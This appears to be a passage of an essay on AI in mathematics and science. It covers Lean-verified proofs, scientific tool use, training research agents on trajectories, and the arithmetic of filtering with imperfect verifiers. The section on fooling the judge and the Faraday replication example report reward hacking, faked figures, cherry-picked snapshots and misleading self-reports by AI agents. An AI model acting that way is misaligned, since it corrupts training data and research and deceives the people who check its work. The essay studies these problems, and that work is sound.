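Sutton is writing about general methods, which can produce very narrow systems. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, could only play chess. AlphaFold learned from large amounts of data, which fits Sutton's advice, but people still use it as a specialised tool. Some tools, such as a microscope or a program that checks proofs, also contain very little advice about how to think. A better model couldn't replace these the way it could replace a pipeline that tells an agent to read papers, then rank ten mechanisms, then choose drugs.

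### Specialised and general systems in mathematics

The most important proof assistant here is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs as code. They can write "sorry" in place of a missing part and carry on as if it were proved (*Calabi-Yau at 50*, 2026), but the proof isn't complete until every such gap is filled.

The AI news site TensorFeed reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal level in 2024 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Both systems were specialised. AlphaGeometry 2 used a formal language for geometry, and DeepMind built AlphaProof around Lean from the outset. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), each of AlphaProof's reasoning steps was a command that Lean had to accept before the system could continue. This is an almost ideal solution to compounding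 errors, because AlphaProof could still pursue a dead end but could not build on an invalid step. Lean was also central to AlphaProof's training.

A year later OpenAI unofficially entered an experimental general-purpose model in the same competition. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without internet access, Lean or other mathematical software. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind's system also scored 35 that year.

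The model was general-purpose, but it still had special preparation. Alex Wei, one of three people on the project, belonged to an OpenAI team devoted to mathematics. He and his colleagues used reinforcement learning and extended the model's reasoning time from minutes to hours. But they deliberately chose methods that could apply outside mathematics, including ways to grade answers longer and more complicated than a single number.

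Wei told Scientific American that some of the proofs ran to five or ten pages without mistakes. Without Lean to catch invalid steps, the model had to avoid errors or find them itself. It also gave no answer to the sixth problem, which Wei took as an early sign that it could recognise what it didn't know. Both results make more sense if the model was good at catching its own errors than if errors simply compounded with each step.

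Unsolved research questions are a harder test than Olympiad problems, which have known solutions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős conjectured that if you place *n* points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only very slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for infinitely many values of *n*, and Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that the number of pairs can be at least *n* to the power 1.014.

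OpenAI says it had not trained this model specifically for mathematics or given it a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, whose key ideas came from algebraic number theory, a branch few people had expected to be relevant. TensorFeed argues that a system trained narrowly on this kind of geometry would have had no reason to look there. If so, broad training can help in research, where nobody knows in advance which subject contains the answer.

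Lean appeared again in August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of Astra, the company's next major model. Astra found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and then it translated each argument into Lean. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for a moving fluid can lead to infinite speeds in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

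People played an important part in that search. OpenAI's researchers assigned agents to the problem after a success with a related one, and had an AI system collect useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. Agents that can run code may also be able to run Lean, so it is unclear from OpenAI's account whether they used it before the final check.

The October results needed much less organisation. OpenAI released work on 372 open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes the company saying that almost all of it came from a single agent given a single prompt. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. This supports Sutton and Liu, because one model with little scaffolding did what would recently have seemed to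 need a specialised system. But OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so it published results on only about one in eleven.

OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the 372, with a complete proof in Lean. The conjecture concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A standard method always gets within about 12% of the best division. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even a slightly better result is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

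*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" and that the paper is almost impossible to read without help from AI. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) also classes the central device as new, though it lets the proof apply an existing theorem unchanged. With Lean, mathematicians could know that the conjecture was true before any of them understood why.

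Many of the other results had no such check. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Xie looked at 38 of the most prominent results and found that 19 had the main theorem labelled as formalised. Someone also has to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians care about. This was easy for a major result on the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, because the statement was only nine lines long.

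In November the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, with no paper. The code is about 17 million lines long, far too much for a person to check by reading.

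| Result | Date | Type of system | Part played by Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad silver-medal level | 2024 | Specialised: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Checked each of AlphaProof's steps |
| Olympiad gold-medal level | 2025 | OpenAI's general-purpose model | None; former medallists graded the proofs |
| Unit-distance disproof | May 2026 | General-purpose model without a special scaffold | None reported; mathematicians checked it |
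| Ten results in mathematics and computer science | August 2026 | Early version of Astra, a general model | Checked the arguments afterwards |
| Navier–Stokes | September 2026 | About 10,000 agents using an internal model | Checked the final proof |
| 372 problems, including Unique Games | October 2026 | Internal model, mostly a single agent | Complete proofs for 42% |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | Mathematician working with Claude | The released proof is entirely in Lean |

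OpenAI called its 2025 and May 2026 models general-purpose. It described the autumn model only as an internal frontier model that did unusually well on its benchmarks, "including mathematics". That description fits a general system, but it doesn't show how much specialised mathematical training the model had.

Even so, the 2025 Olympiad result shows that a general model can write difficult proofs without calling AlphaProof or Lean. AlphaProof had used Lean as part of its search, but in the later results Lean was mainly used to confirm what general models had found.

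### Tools as components and as checks

Mathematics suits a model working alone unusually well because its arguments are text, which a reader or a computer can check without a laboratory. Drug projects, by contrast, depend on the shapes of molecules, and a chemist can't easily tell from a written description whether one molecule will fit inside another. The essay *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* argues that agents will keep using scientific software partly for this reason. Its author builds such software at the company Rowan and admits to a bias.

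A docking program, for example, tries many positions of a small molecule inside a pocket on a protein and scores how well each one fits. If an agent wrongly expects its new drug candidate to fit the pocket, docking can show that the molecule is too big. According to the essay, docking is bad at predicting how strongly a molecule will bind, so passing the test means little, but a failure can save weeks of laboratory work. In the earlier calculation, a check like this raises the share of failures that the agent notices.

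Efficiency is another reason to keep specialised tools, even where a general model can do at least part of their job. The essay reports that Claude can predict nuclear magnetic resonance measurements, which chemists use to identify molecules, about as accurately as two standard commercial programs. But a dedicated prediction program uses far less computation, just as a calculator needs less than a language model to do arithmetic. Familiar tools also leave a record that human chemists can follow when they want to know why an agent chose a molecule.

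ToolUniverse applies the same idea on a large scale. Gao, Zhu and Zitnik (2025), in *From Models to Scientists*, describe it as a common system through which a language model can find and use more than 600 scientific tools, including databases, simulators and predictive models. ChemCrow had 18 tools in 2023. One part of ToolUniverse searches for a suitable tool, and another checks that the agent's request makes sense, runs the tool and returns the result in a standard form.

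Gao and colleagues connected ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools, to Gemini-CLI, a general agent from Google, and asked for safer and more effective alternatives to lovastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The agent searched the literature and identified the enzyme that lovastatin blocks. It noted that blocking the enzyme outside the liver could cause unwanted effects, and collected similar molecules from a chemical database. For dozens of them, it used the model Boltz-2 to estimate how tightly they would bind to the enzyme and another model, ADMET-AI, to predict how the body would absorb and process them. One strong candidate was pravastatin, an existing drug with fewer unwanted effects, and another was already patented.

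This illustrates well how a general agent can use specialised tools as components, but it is weaker evidence that the agent needed them. A language model might well suggest pravastatin from its training data, and Gao and colleagues don't describe a run without the tools. ToolUniverse can also write and test new tools from plain-English descriptions, which could make an agent less dependent on tools built by people.

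*ReproBAIT* (2026) tests that possibility more directly by asking general coding agents to rebuild specialised biology tools. The agents had considerable success with ProteinMPNN, which proposes amino-acid sequences for a protein of a given shape. Their version often chose the same amino acids as the real protein. A rebuilt tool for generating molecules also produced mostly valid chemical structures. But the agents failed to reproduce the intended behaviour of RFdiffusion3, a more complex protein-design tool. Some attempts still scored well on a standard measure of whether a design is workable, so an agent relying on that score would have missed the failure.

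Agents can already replace some tools, and *ReproBAIT* predicts that agents will improve, which would make them less dependent on particular software. They would still benefit from earlier researchers' work, because these tools learn from large collections of measured proteins or known molecules, and because rebuilding a tool is easier than inventing the idea behind it.

Some of the components are general. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, a system trained to use a coding agent. When researchers replaced the model inside the coding agent, GPT-5.4 mini, with the stronger GPT-5.5, an early version of Faraday did better on new tasks without retraining. Faraday needed a tool that could write code, but not the particular one it had trained with.

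### Which version of the objection succeeds?

The success of general models has so far not refuted the claim that specialised tools must come first. Specialised systems reached a high level in olympiad mathematics about a year before general ones, and Sutton's own account gives a reason to expect that order. None of the general systems discussed here finished whole projects in a field that had no useful specialised tools. But a one-year lead is short, and if general models keep improving, they may reach some neglected fields before anyone builds specialised tools for those fields.

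The objection works much better against the claim that later systems depend on earlier ones. The strong form of that claim, that nobody could build the later system without the earlier one, is false for writing proofs if it means that the later system must call the earlier one. A weaker form still holds for checking. Mathematicians could have checked the October proofs by hand, but it would have taken far longer, and for 17 million lines of code it would hardly have been possible. In drug discovery the question is still open. Settling it would require comparing the same agent with and without its specialised tools, on projects where a laboratory checks the answers.

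A model that calls no tools can still depend on them through its training data. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained its 2025 Olympiad model on proofs from earlier systems or proofs checked by Lean, so the model's result doesn't rule out this dependence.

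## How can the records of research tools train later research agents?

How much a later agent can learn from a research tool's records depends on what they contain and whether anyone can tell which attempts were good.

### What published papers leave out

The researcher in the enzyme example had to trace low readings to bad reagents before she learned that the enzyme clumps in the heat. Her paper would probably describe only the last experiment. A language model trained on it could learn that the enzyme clumps and how to write up such a result, but almost nothing about what to do when every reading is low.

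A further problem, which the blogger shash42 points to in *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, is that papers state their main findings in the abstract and introduction. Language models learn by predicting each piece of text from the text before it, so they can predict much of the rest of a paper without working anything out. Papers still teach models a great deal about facts and methods, but they are much weaker as examples of how to make decisions during a project.

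A trajectory records a researcher's decisions by pairing each situation with what the researcher did next. These pairs can help train an agent, whose main job is choosing what to do next.

Experts' working habits can be worth recording even when they seem too obvious to publish. Anthropic describes a team that used Claude to diagnose rare diseases and found that Claude's approach differed a lot from a clinician's. The team interviewed an expert, wrote down the diagnostic process step by step and taught it to Claude, which then performed well. This is an anecdote, but Claude lacked knowledge of procedure, which papers tend to omit.

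Research tools now produce such records as a by-product. One user told The Scientist that Claude Science, Anthropic's application for researchers, displays each step, the code it runs and the reason for it. DIGIT reports that users can also split a session in two and compare different analyses. A split session could be especially useful for training because it records two decisions made in the same situation and how each turned out. Neither outlet reports that Anthropic trains models on these sessions.

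Trajectories have gaps too. Software can log a command but not a conversation beside the microscope, and the explanation a model generates for a step may not reflect what led to it. Many attempts also go badly, so developers need to decide which ones to train a new model to imitate.

### Learning by imitation

The simplest way to use a trajectory is to train a model to imitate it. Developers split the record into steps and, at each one, give the model the goal and everything that has happened so far (*h*). Training makes the recorded next action (*a*) more likely by raising the sum of log P(*a* | *h*) over all the steps. Suppose a script crashes, and the model assigns a 60% probability to running it again unchanged and 10% to reading the error message. If the recorded agent read the message, training raises the 10% and lowers the probability of the alternatives.

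Cai and Behl (2026), in *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, tried this for machine learning research. They needed far more tasks than people could easily write, so they had GPT-5 propose 1,000 topics. For each topic, GPT-5 wrote a task, suggested a public dataset, and produced a simple working program to improve and a script to score the improvements. The software searched for the dataset and dropped the task if nothing matched. A GPT-5 agent then tried the task. If the code crashed, GPT-5 was given the error messages and asked to fix it. About 500 tasks remained after those that kept crashing were dropped.

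GPT-5 then served as the teacher model, attempting each task up to 256 times. Cai and Behl kept about 34,000 trajectories in which it submitted at least one working solution. They used these to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on MLGym, a set of 13 machine learning tasks in which an agent has 50 rounds to improve a program. Training raised the combined score by 9% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one.

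In a later version, Cai and Behl call the method ML-AutoResearch and report somewhat smaller gains. They use 555 tasks and a stricter filter that leaves about 17,000 trajectories. Over three rounds of evaluation, gains averaged 5.7% for the 4B model, 9.1% for the 8B model and 5.9% for a new 14B model.

Some of the improvement could come from learning MLGym's format, which the training tasks also used. But the filtering experiments suggest that the content matters too. Models did better when trained only on trajectories that beat the starting program than when trained on all trajectories, although both sets had the same format. Training only on complete trajectories also worked better than training on a larger set that included ones cut off at the length limit, so it seems to help to include the end of an attempt.

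Before training, the models often got stuck in loops, making one useless edit after another until they ran out of rounds. After training, they mostly escaped these loops, and their most common failure was submitting an answer in the wrong format. We would expect this change if trajectories teach models how to recover from failure, a process that papers leave out.

The evidence is weaker for other teachers. When Cai and Behl replaced GPT-5's trajectories with about 2,100 from the open model Qwen3-32B, the average gain was only about 3%. The 8B student's score rose from 1.58 to 1.75 in one round of evaluation, fell from 0.63 to 0.55 in another, and hardly changed in the third. The 14B student improved in all three rounds, but by as little as 1.6%. Training the same model on an equal amount of ordinary code would help show how much of the gain requires records of research.

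### How AlphaProof learned from its own proofs

Imitation needs a teacher that can already do the task reasonably well. Expert iteration instead trains a model on its own successful attempts. A clear example is AlphaProof, whose training Thomas Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025.

DeepMind started with a language model trained on a large amount of code and mathematics, then trained it further on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean, a proof-checking language. The model learned to write plausible steps, but there were far too few human proofs in Lean to make it very good. DeepMind therefore used another model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. That model translated many of the problems in several ways, producing about 80 million formal statements without proofs.

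AlphaProof then went through the following loop:

1. It took a statement and searched for a proof, trying many possible steps and giving more attention to promising lines. It also tried to prove the opposite, in case the statement was false.
2. Lean rejected invalid steps and confirmed when a proof was complete.
3. DeepMind trained the model on the successful proofs and disproofs, so that it became more likely to choose similar steps in similar situations.
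4. The improved model returned to the statements, where it could now solve some that had been out of reach.

One attempt to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even might test 3 + 5 and 7 + 9, which doesn't prove anything about other numbers. Another might write the numbers as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, add them to get 2*a* + 2*b* + 2, and factor out 2. Lean would accept only the second, and training would make that kind of rewriting more likely next time. A problem about the sum of two odd squares might then become easier, and its proof would be added to the training data.

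The loop can improve on its starting examples because search finds proofs that the model would rarely write on its first try. DeepMind trained the model on these proofs so that it needed less search to find them. DeepMind also used the loop during the 2024 Olympiad. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated a huge number of easier or related versions, trained on those it could solve, and gradually worked towards the original.

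If the translating model accidentally changed a problem, AlphaProof could still learn from the steps of a proof of the changed version, because that proof was valid. Most research has no equivalent. If an agent misunderstands a biological question, its analysis may be worthless even if it carries out every step carefully.

DeepMind calls the process reinforcement learning, and the distinction between the two terms is unclear. Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, which is the important point for other fields.

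### The arithmetic of filtering

Most verifiers make more mistakes than Lean, and even a low error rate can leave many wrong attempts in the training data. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 50 are right. A verifier that accepts all the right attempts and 5% of the wrong ones will keep 50 right attempts and, on average, 47.5 wrong ones. About 49% of the data it keeps is wrong, even though it judged about 95% of the attempts correctly.

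In general, let *p* be the share of attempts that are right, *s* the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The right data that it keeps is *ps* of the total, and the wrong data is (1 − *p*)*f*. So the share of the kept data that is wrong is:

(1 − *p*)*f* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The ratio of right to wrong data is easier to remember. It starts at *p*/(1 − *p*), and filtering multiplies it by *s*/*f*. In the example, there is one right attempt for every 19 wrong ones before filtering, and filtering with the verifier raises the ratio 20-fold, to 20 right for every 19 wrong.

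The table shows the wrong share of the kept data when the verifier accepts every right attempt.

| Attempts that are right | Accepts 5% of wrong attempts | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 49% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 91% | 67% | 17% |

A verifier that works well for easy tasks can be nearly useless for hard ones. To keep wrong attempts below 10% of those it accepts, a verifier can accept only about one in 170 wrong attempts when 5% of all attempts are right, and only about one in 1,800 when 0.5% are right. Verification is probably especially difficult for open research problems, because few attempts succeed and the failures can be hard to spot.

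Making more attempts doesn't reduce the share of wrong data, because it increases right and wrong data in the same proportion. A stricter verifier can reduce it, even if it also rejects some right attempts. In the original example, a verifier that accepted half the right attempts and 0.5% of the wrong ones would reduce the wrong share from 49% to 16%.

A second check helps most if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose it also accepts every right attempt and 5% of wrong ones, independently of the first. Keeping only the attempts that pass both checks reduces the share that are wrong to about 5%. But if the second check accepts half of the wrong attempts that the first accepted, the share falls only to 32%. Two language models may well accept the same persuasive but wrong argument, so using both could be much less useful than running an experiment.

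Ordinary experiments don't solve the problem by themselves, though. At the conventional 5% significance threshold, a test gives a positive result about one time in 20 when there is no effect. If 5% of the hypotheses are true and the experiment detects 80% of the true ones, about 54% of the positive results are false. John Ioannidis used this kind of calculation in 2005 to argue that most published research findings are false. Repeating the experiment can make the results much more reliable, but it takes time and materials.

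The formula doesn't measure how much harm wrong data does. Random mistakes may partly cancel out, but a mistake that the verifier regularly accepts will recur in the training data, and the system will learn it. But the formula suggests that fields without good verifiers should start with easier tasks, where more attempts are right, or with parts of a project that people can check. For example, a system can learn to write a correct analysis program before it learns to choose a research question.

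### Turning old papers into exercises

Reinforcement learning can use finer scores than right or wrong, so it suits some tasks that have no automatic checker like Lean. The scores must usually be higher for better attempts. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* describes how Damon Falck and colleagues used such scores to train Faraday, the system that directs a coding agent.

The researchers made 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science, published between 1990 and 2026. For each task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro removed one figure that reported results. The agent reads the rest of the paper and has an hour to reproduce the missing figure using one-seventh of a graphics processor. This is often much less computation than the original experiment used, so the agent has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the same claim.

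Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a scoring guide for each task without seeing the missing figure. GPT-5.5 then judged the attempts, with access to the original figure and the agent's code, which it could rerun. It gave scores from 0 to 1 for how closely the figure resembled the original, how well it supported the paper's claim, how faithfully the experiment tested that claim, how well the agent used the available computation, and how honest the agent was. The agent's score was the average of these five scores.

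Faraday made eight attempts at each task. Training made the behaviour in above-average attempts more likely and the behaviour in below-average ones less likely. If the average was 0.5, for instance, training encouraged the behaviour in an attempt that scored 0.7 and discouraged the behaviour in one that scored 0.4. The judge scored every attempt three times to reduce the role of luck. It also divided the credit among the steps, because a successful attempt can include useless steps that the agent shouldn't repeat.

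Faraday is built on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model. With the same tools but without this training, Qwen scored lower than all the other agents. After training, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on them. On 68 new tasks about AI in science, it beat both on 60%, with average scores 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Twenty-four rounds of automatic revisions to GPT-5.5's instructions barely narrowed the gap.

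What the training may have taught can be seen in a task from a 2002 paper on neural networks that learn to produce precisely timed signals. When the first training run failed, Faraday's coding agent started setting the network's internal numbers by hand, which would have produced the right signal without learning. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. On the same task, GPT-5.5 working alone pushed the network towards the expected result and picked a favourable snapshot.

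All these scores depend on the judge. The researchers asked people with research training to rank some of the same attempts, choosing tasks where the judge disagreed most with a simpler judge. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the judge's agreement with people was 0.19, while two people's agreement with each other was 0.30. Rankings from both the judge and people are therefore noisy on these difficult cases. In a separate test of 41 attempts where the judge strongly favoured Faraday, people preferred it to both rivals in 29 (about 71%), compared with about a third expected by chance.

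Faraday learned mostly from its own trajectories, so its success doesn't show that an archive of older agents' records would have helped. Earlier AI systems contributed in other ways, by preparing the tasks, writing the scoring guides, judging the attempts and doing much of the coding. The papers were also useful, even though they leave out much of the research process, because someone who reproduces a figure has to work out the missing decisions and so gets practice in making them.

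### Do the gains carry over to open-ended research?

Some of the gains carry over to new tasks. Cai and Behl tested their models on MLAgentBench, another set of machine learning tasks with different code and scoring. All three model sizes improved, and the largest improved most. On their first attempt, the models also found better settings for training a small language model, which improved its text prediction by 5%. Copied test questions are unlikely to explain these gains, since the training and test tasks shared no run of eight words, and only six of the 555 training tasks were at least moderately similar to a test task.

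Faraday also performed well on altered versions of its usual exercises. The researchers had Claude alter experiments from 10 papers by changing either the dataset or the claim to test. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 resulting tasks, although nobody had compared the judge's verdicts with people's on tasks of this kind. In another test, which allowed up to eight hours and eight powerful processors, Faraday beat Claude on five of eight full-size replications. Each agent had only one attempt per task, so that result could easily have gone the other way.

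All of these tasks give the agent a question. In MLGym the agent tries to raise a score, and with the altered papers it tests a claim. Neither experiment measures whether an agent can find a question worth asking or recognise that a surprising result matters more than the original goal. The results are evidence that training on research tasks improves agents at similar tasks, but much weaker evidence that it improves them at open-ended discovery.

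shash42 offers a reason to expect broader gains. Training on a vast range of text gave language models abilities that nobody had trained separately, and practice across a vast range of research might do the same. Researchers have to plan over long periods, deal with uncertainty and learn as much as they can from a few experiments. An agent that trained on enough different projects might learn these general skills. This is an argument about training on a much larger scale than either experiment attempted, and shash42 admits to having little clarity on what the training loop would look like.

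Time is one obstacle. Each update to Faraday used eight attempts at each of 10 tasks, with a limit of one hour per attempt, for a total of up to 80 hours of work. If each attempt took a month, one update would need 80 months of experiments. A company could run many computer experiments at once, but doing the same with animals or scarce materials would be much harder. Physical results can also help train predictive models, which raises different problems.

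### Learning to fool the judge

An agent that learns from scores may learn to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw a model training on programming problems learn to end the program before all the tests had run. The testing software counted this as success, so training reinforced the behavior.

An agent asked to reproduce a figure can often cheat by guessing what the figure should look like and drawing it. Suppose such a fake scores 1.0 for resemblance, 0.6 for supporting the claim, 0.2 for its use of computation, and 0 for both faithfulness of the experiment and honesty, for an average of 0.36. An honest attempt with messy results might score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in the same order, for an average of 0.70. A judge that looked only at the figure would prefer the fake. The judge in Faraday's training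 also reads the code, so it should prefer the honest attempt if it reads carefully enough to detect the fake.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* suggests that judging a whole attempt afterwards may reduce reward hacking, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed test. The examples of Faraday's behaviour are consistent with this, and the judge rated Faraday's honesty about as highly as Claude's. But the judge was also a model with fairly stable preferences, and an agent could learn those over thousands of attempts even if it never saw the scoring guide. Agents sometimes write misleading accounts of their work, so a judge has to check what they did as well as what they report.

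The filtering formula shows how this could undo the benefits of training. Suppose a model doubles its success rate from 5% to 10%, but also becomes better at fooling the verifier, which now accepts 20% of its wrong attempts instead of 5%. The wrong share of the kept data rises from 49% to 64%, so the next round of training data is worse even though the model has improved. Developers could detect this by having people regularly check a random sample of accepted attempts, and by keeping some tests out of training.

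### Can a student do better than its teacher?

A model that imitates another may inherit its weaknesses. Cai and Behl acknowledge that their training data contains no solutions to tasks GPT-5 couldn't solve. GPT-5 also wrote and tested the tasks, so topics it handled badly could be missing from the data. And the student model trains on situations that GPT-5 got into, which may not include the student's own typical mistakes.

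Filtering can raise this limit. A teacher that solves a task only 0.5% of the time has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A student trained on that success might then solve the task more often than the teacher does. But the verifier has to find the rare good attempt among many bad ones, and if the teacher never succeeds, the student has no successful attempt to learn from.

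A model that learns from its own attempts has more room to improve. AlphaProof started from human proofs but later found its own, which Lean could check even if no person had thought of them. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 even though GPT-5.5 was both its judge and, in the final stage of training, its coding tool. This is possible because judging an experiment can be easier than designing one. Because Faraday still relied on GPT-5.5 to write code, the result shows that a small model can improve a larger one's work by directing it, not that the small model is the better scientist on its own.

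### Whose records can companies use?

GPT-5 generated Cai and Behl's trajectories, and Faraday's exercises came from published papers, so neither experiment needed researchers' private records. But researchers' sessions with AI tools contain failed experiments and unpublished ideas that are hard to find anywhere else. That makes records of these sessions valuable for training and gives researchers good reason to care who uses them.

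A dispute over training agents on such records began in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing method, first drew attention as an odd pattern of repeated DNA. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the agents surveyed enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Some of these enzymes, in large viruses that infect bacteria, sat beside a partner gene and a series of repeats about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic named the system ART.

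Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the enzyme system announced as Claude's discovery. He and his colleagues had studied these enzymes for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models for three, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*. They had not published their findings. Mestre said the overlap included the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar proteins, as Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) reports. He had discussed unpublished work with Claude, and extensions gave it access to some of his team's Google Drive files and Slack messages. He worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models, but said he couldn't establish whether it had.

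Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic's denial, which states that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts". Anthropic also said that its molecular biology team had no access to such transcripts, and that the company knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

The similarity between the two findings is fairly weak evidence that one came from the other. Anyone who examines the same viruses closely could notice the same repeats, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many researchers already knew about these systems. Yoon and colleagues say the session records show Claude finding the repeats by reading the DNA itself. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That supports Anthropic's account, though a record of the search can't show everything that influenced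 the model during training.

An independent auditor could test the denial more directly by searching the training data for Mestre's unpublished material and for "jumbotrons", his team's nickname for the enzymes. Anthropic could also repeat the search using a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his work. If that model flagged the same system, the finding could be explained without his records.

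Mestre told Anadolu Ajansı that he would call the work AI-assisted rather than autonomous even if Claude had reached the result independently, because people had given it a narrow problem and data that experts had already prepared. In its technical report, Anthropic describes the initial search as free of human intervention but says its researchers directed the later analysis. The system's function was also still unknown, and some biologists regard working that out as the real discovery, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

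Mestre wants AI companies to ask for explicit consent instead of relying on unclear default settings and to separate the data a model sees while answering from the data used to train it. He also wants clear rules on how long companies keep data and controls that let researchers check which connected accounts an agent can open. Meanwhile, he has said he will stop using Claude.

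## Can machine-made predictions and experimental results train later scientific models?

Research tools produce results as well as records, and developers can train later models on these results, such as protein shapes from a structure predictor or measurements from a robotic laboratory. A model's predictions are based on what it has already learned, whereas measurements can contradict what it has learned.

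Suppose AlphaFold predicts that a loop in the plastic-digesting enzyme is rigid when it is actually floppy. Running AlphaFold on a thousand close relatives of the enzyme will probably repeat the mistake, and a model trained on those predictions will learn it, whereas one experiment could expose it. Information theory has a general version of this point, called the data-processing inequality. If the world affects a set of predictions only through the data used to make them, the predictions can't contain more information about the world than that data does.

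Predictions can still be good training material, because a model doesn't learn everything it could from its data. If a model can estimate which of its predictions are probably right, developers can keep only those. Predictions can also cover many cases that nobody has measured, and the output of one task can be a useful input for another. Protein structure is the best example because developers have used predictions in all of these ways.

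### How AlphaFold learned from its own predictions

Measuring the structure of a single protein can take months or years. By 2021 biologists had done it for about 100,000 different proteins, but they knew the amino-acid sequences of billions. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how they put some of those other sequences to use:

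1. They trained AlphaFold 2 on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.
2. They used the trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 varied sequences.
3. They kept only the predictions in which the network had high confidence.
4. They trained the same kind of network again from scratch, on a mixture of measured structures and the predictions they had kept.

The second network was considerably more accurate than one trained on measured structures alone, although that one was already good.

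AlphaFold improved by training on its own predictions partly because the second network had to reach them from less evidence than the first. AlphaFold receives a protein's sequence together with related sequences from other organisms. If two amino acids tend to change together across these relatives, they are often close together in the folded protein. During retraining, the second network often saw only some of the relatives, or only a section of the protein, so it couldn't easily copy the first network's method. The improvement doesn't break the rule about information, because the 350,000 sequences were real biological data. They contained evidence about which amino acids change together, and the first network's predictions turned that evidence into examples the second could learn from.

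The procedure depends on AlphaFold's confidence scores being a good guide to its accuracy. Jumper and colleagues checked this on 10,795 newer protein chains, measuring both confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, accuracy was 0.997 times the confidence score, minus 1.17, so a prediction with a confidence of 90 had an accuracy of about 89. The correlation was 0.76, so confidence explained about 58% of the variation in accuracy. A confidence filter can therefore remove many bad predictions, but it will miss some that have high confidence scores.

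### What later models gained and inherited

AlphaFold's predictions soon covered far more than biologists had measured. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%, including 36% with very high confidence. The public database later grew to the 200 million proteins mentioned earlier.

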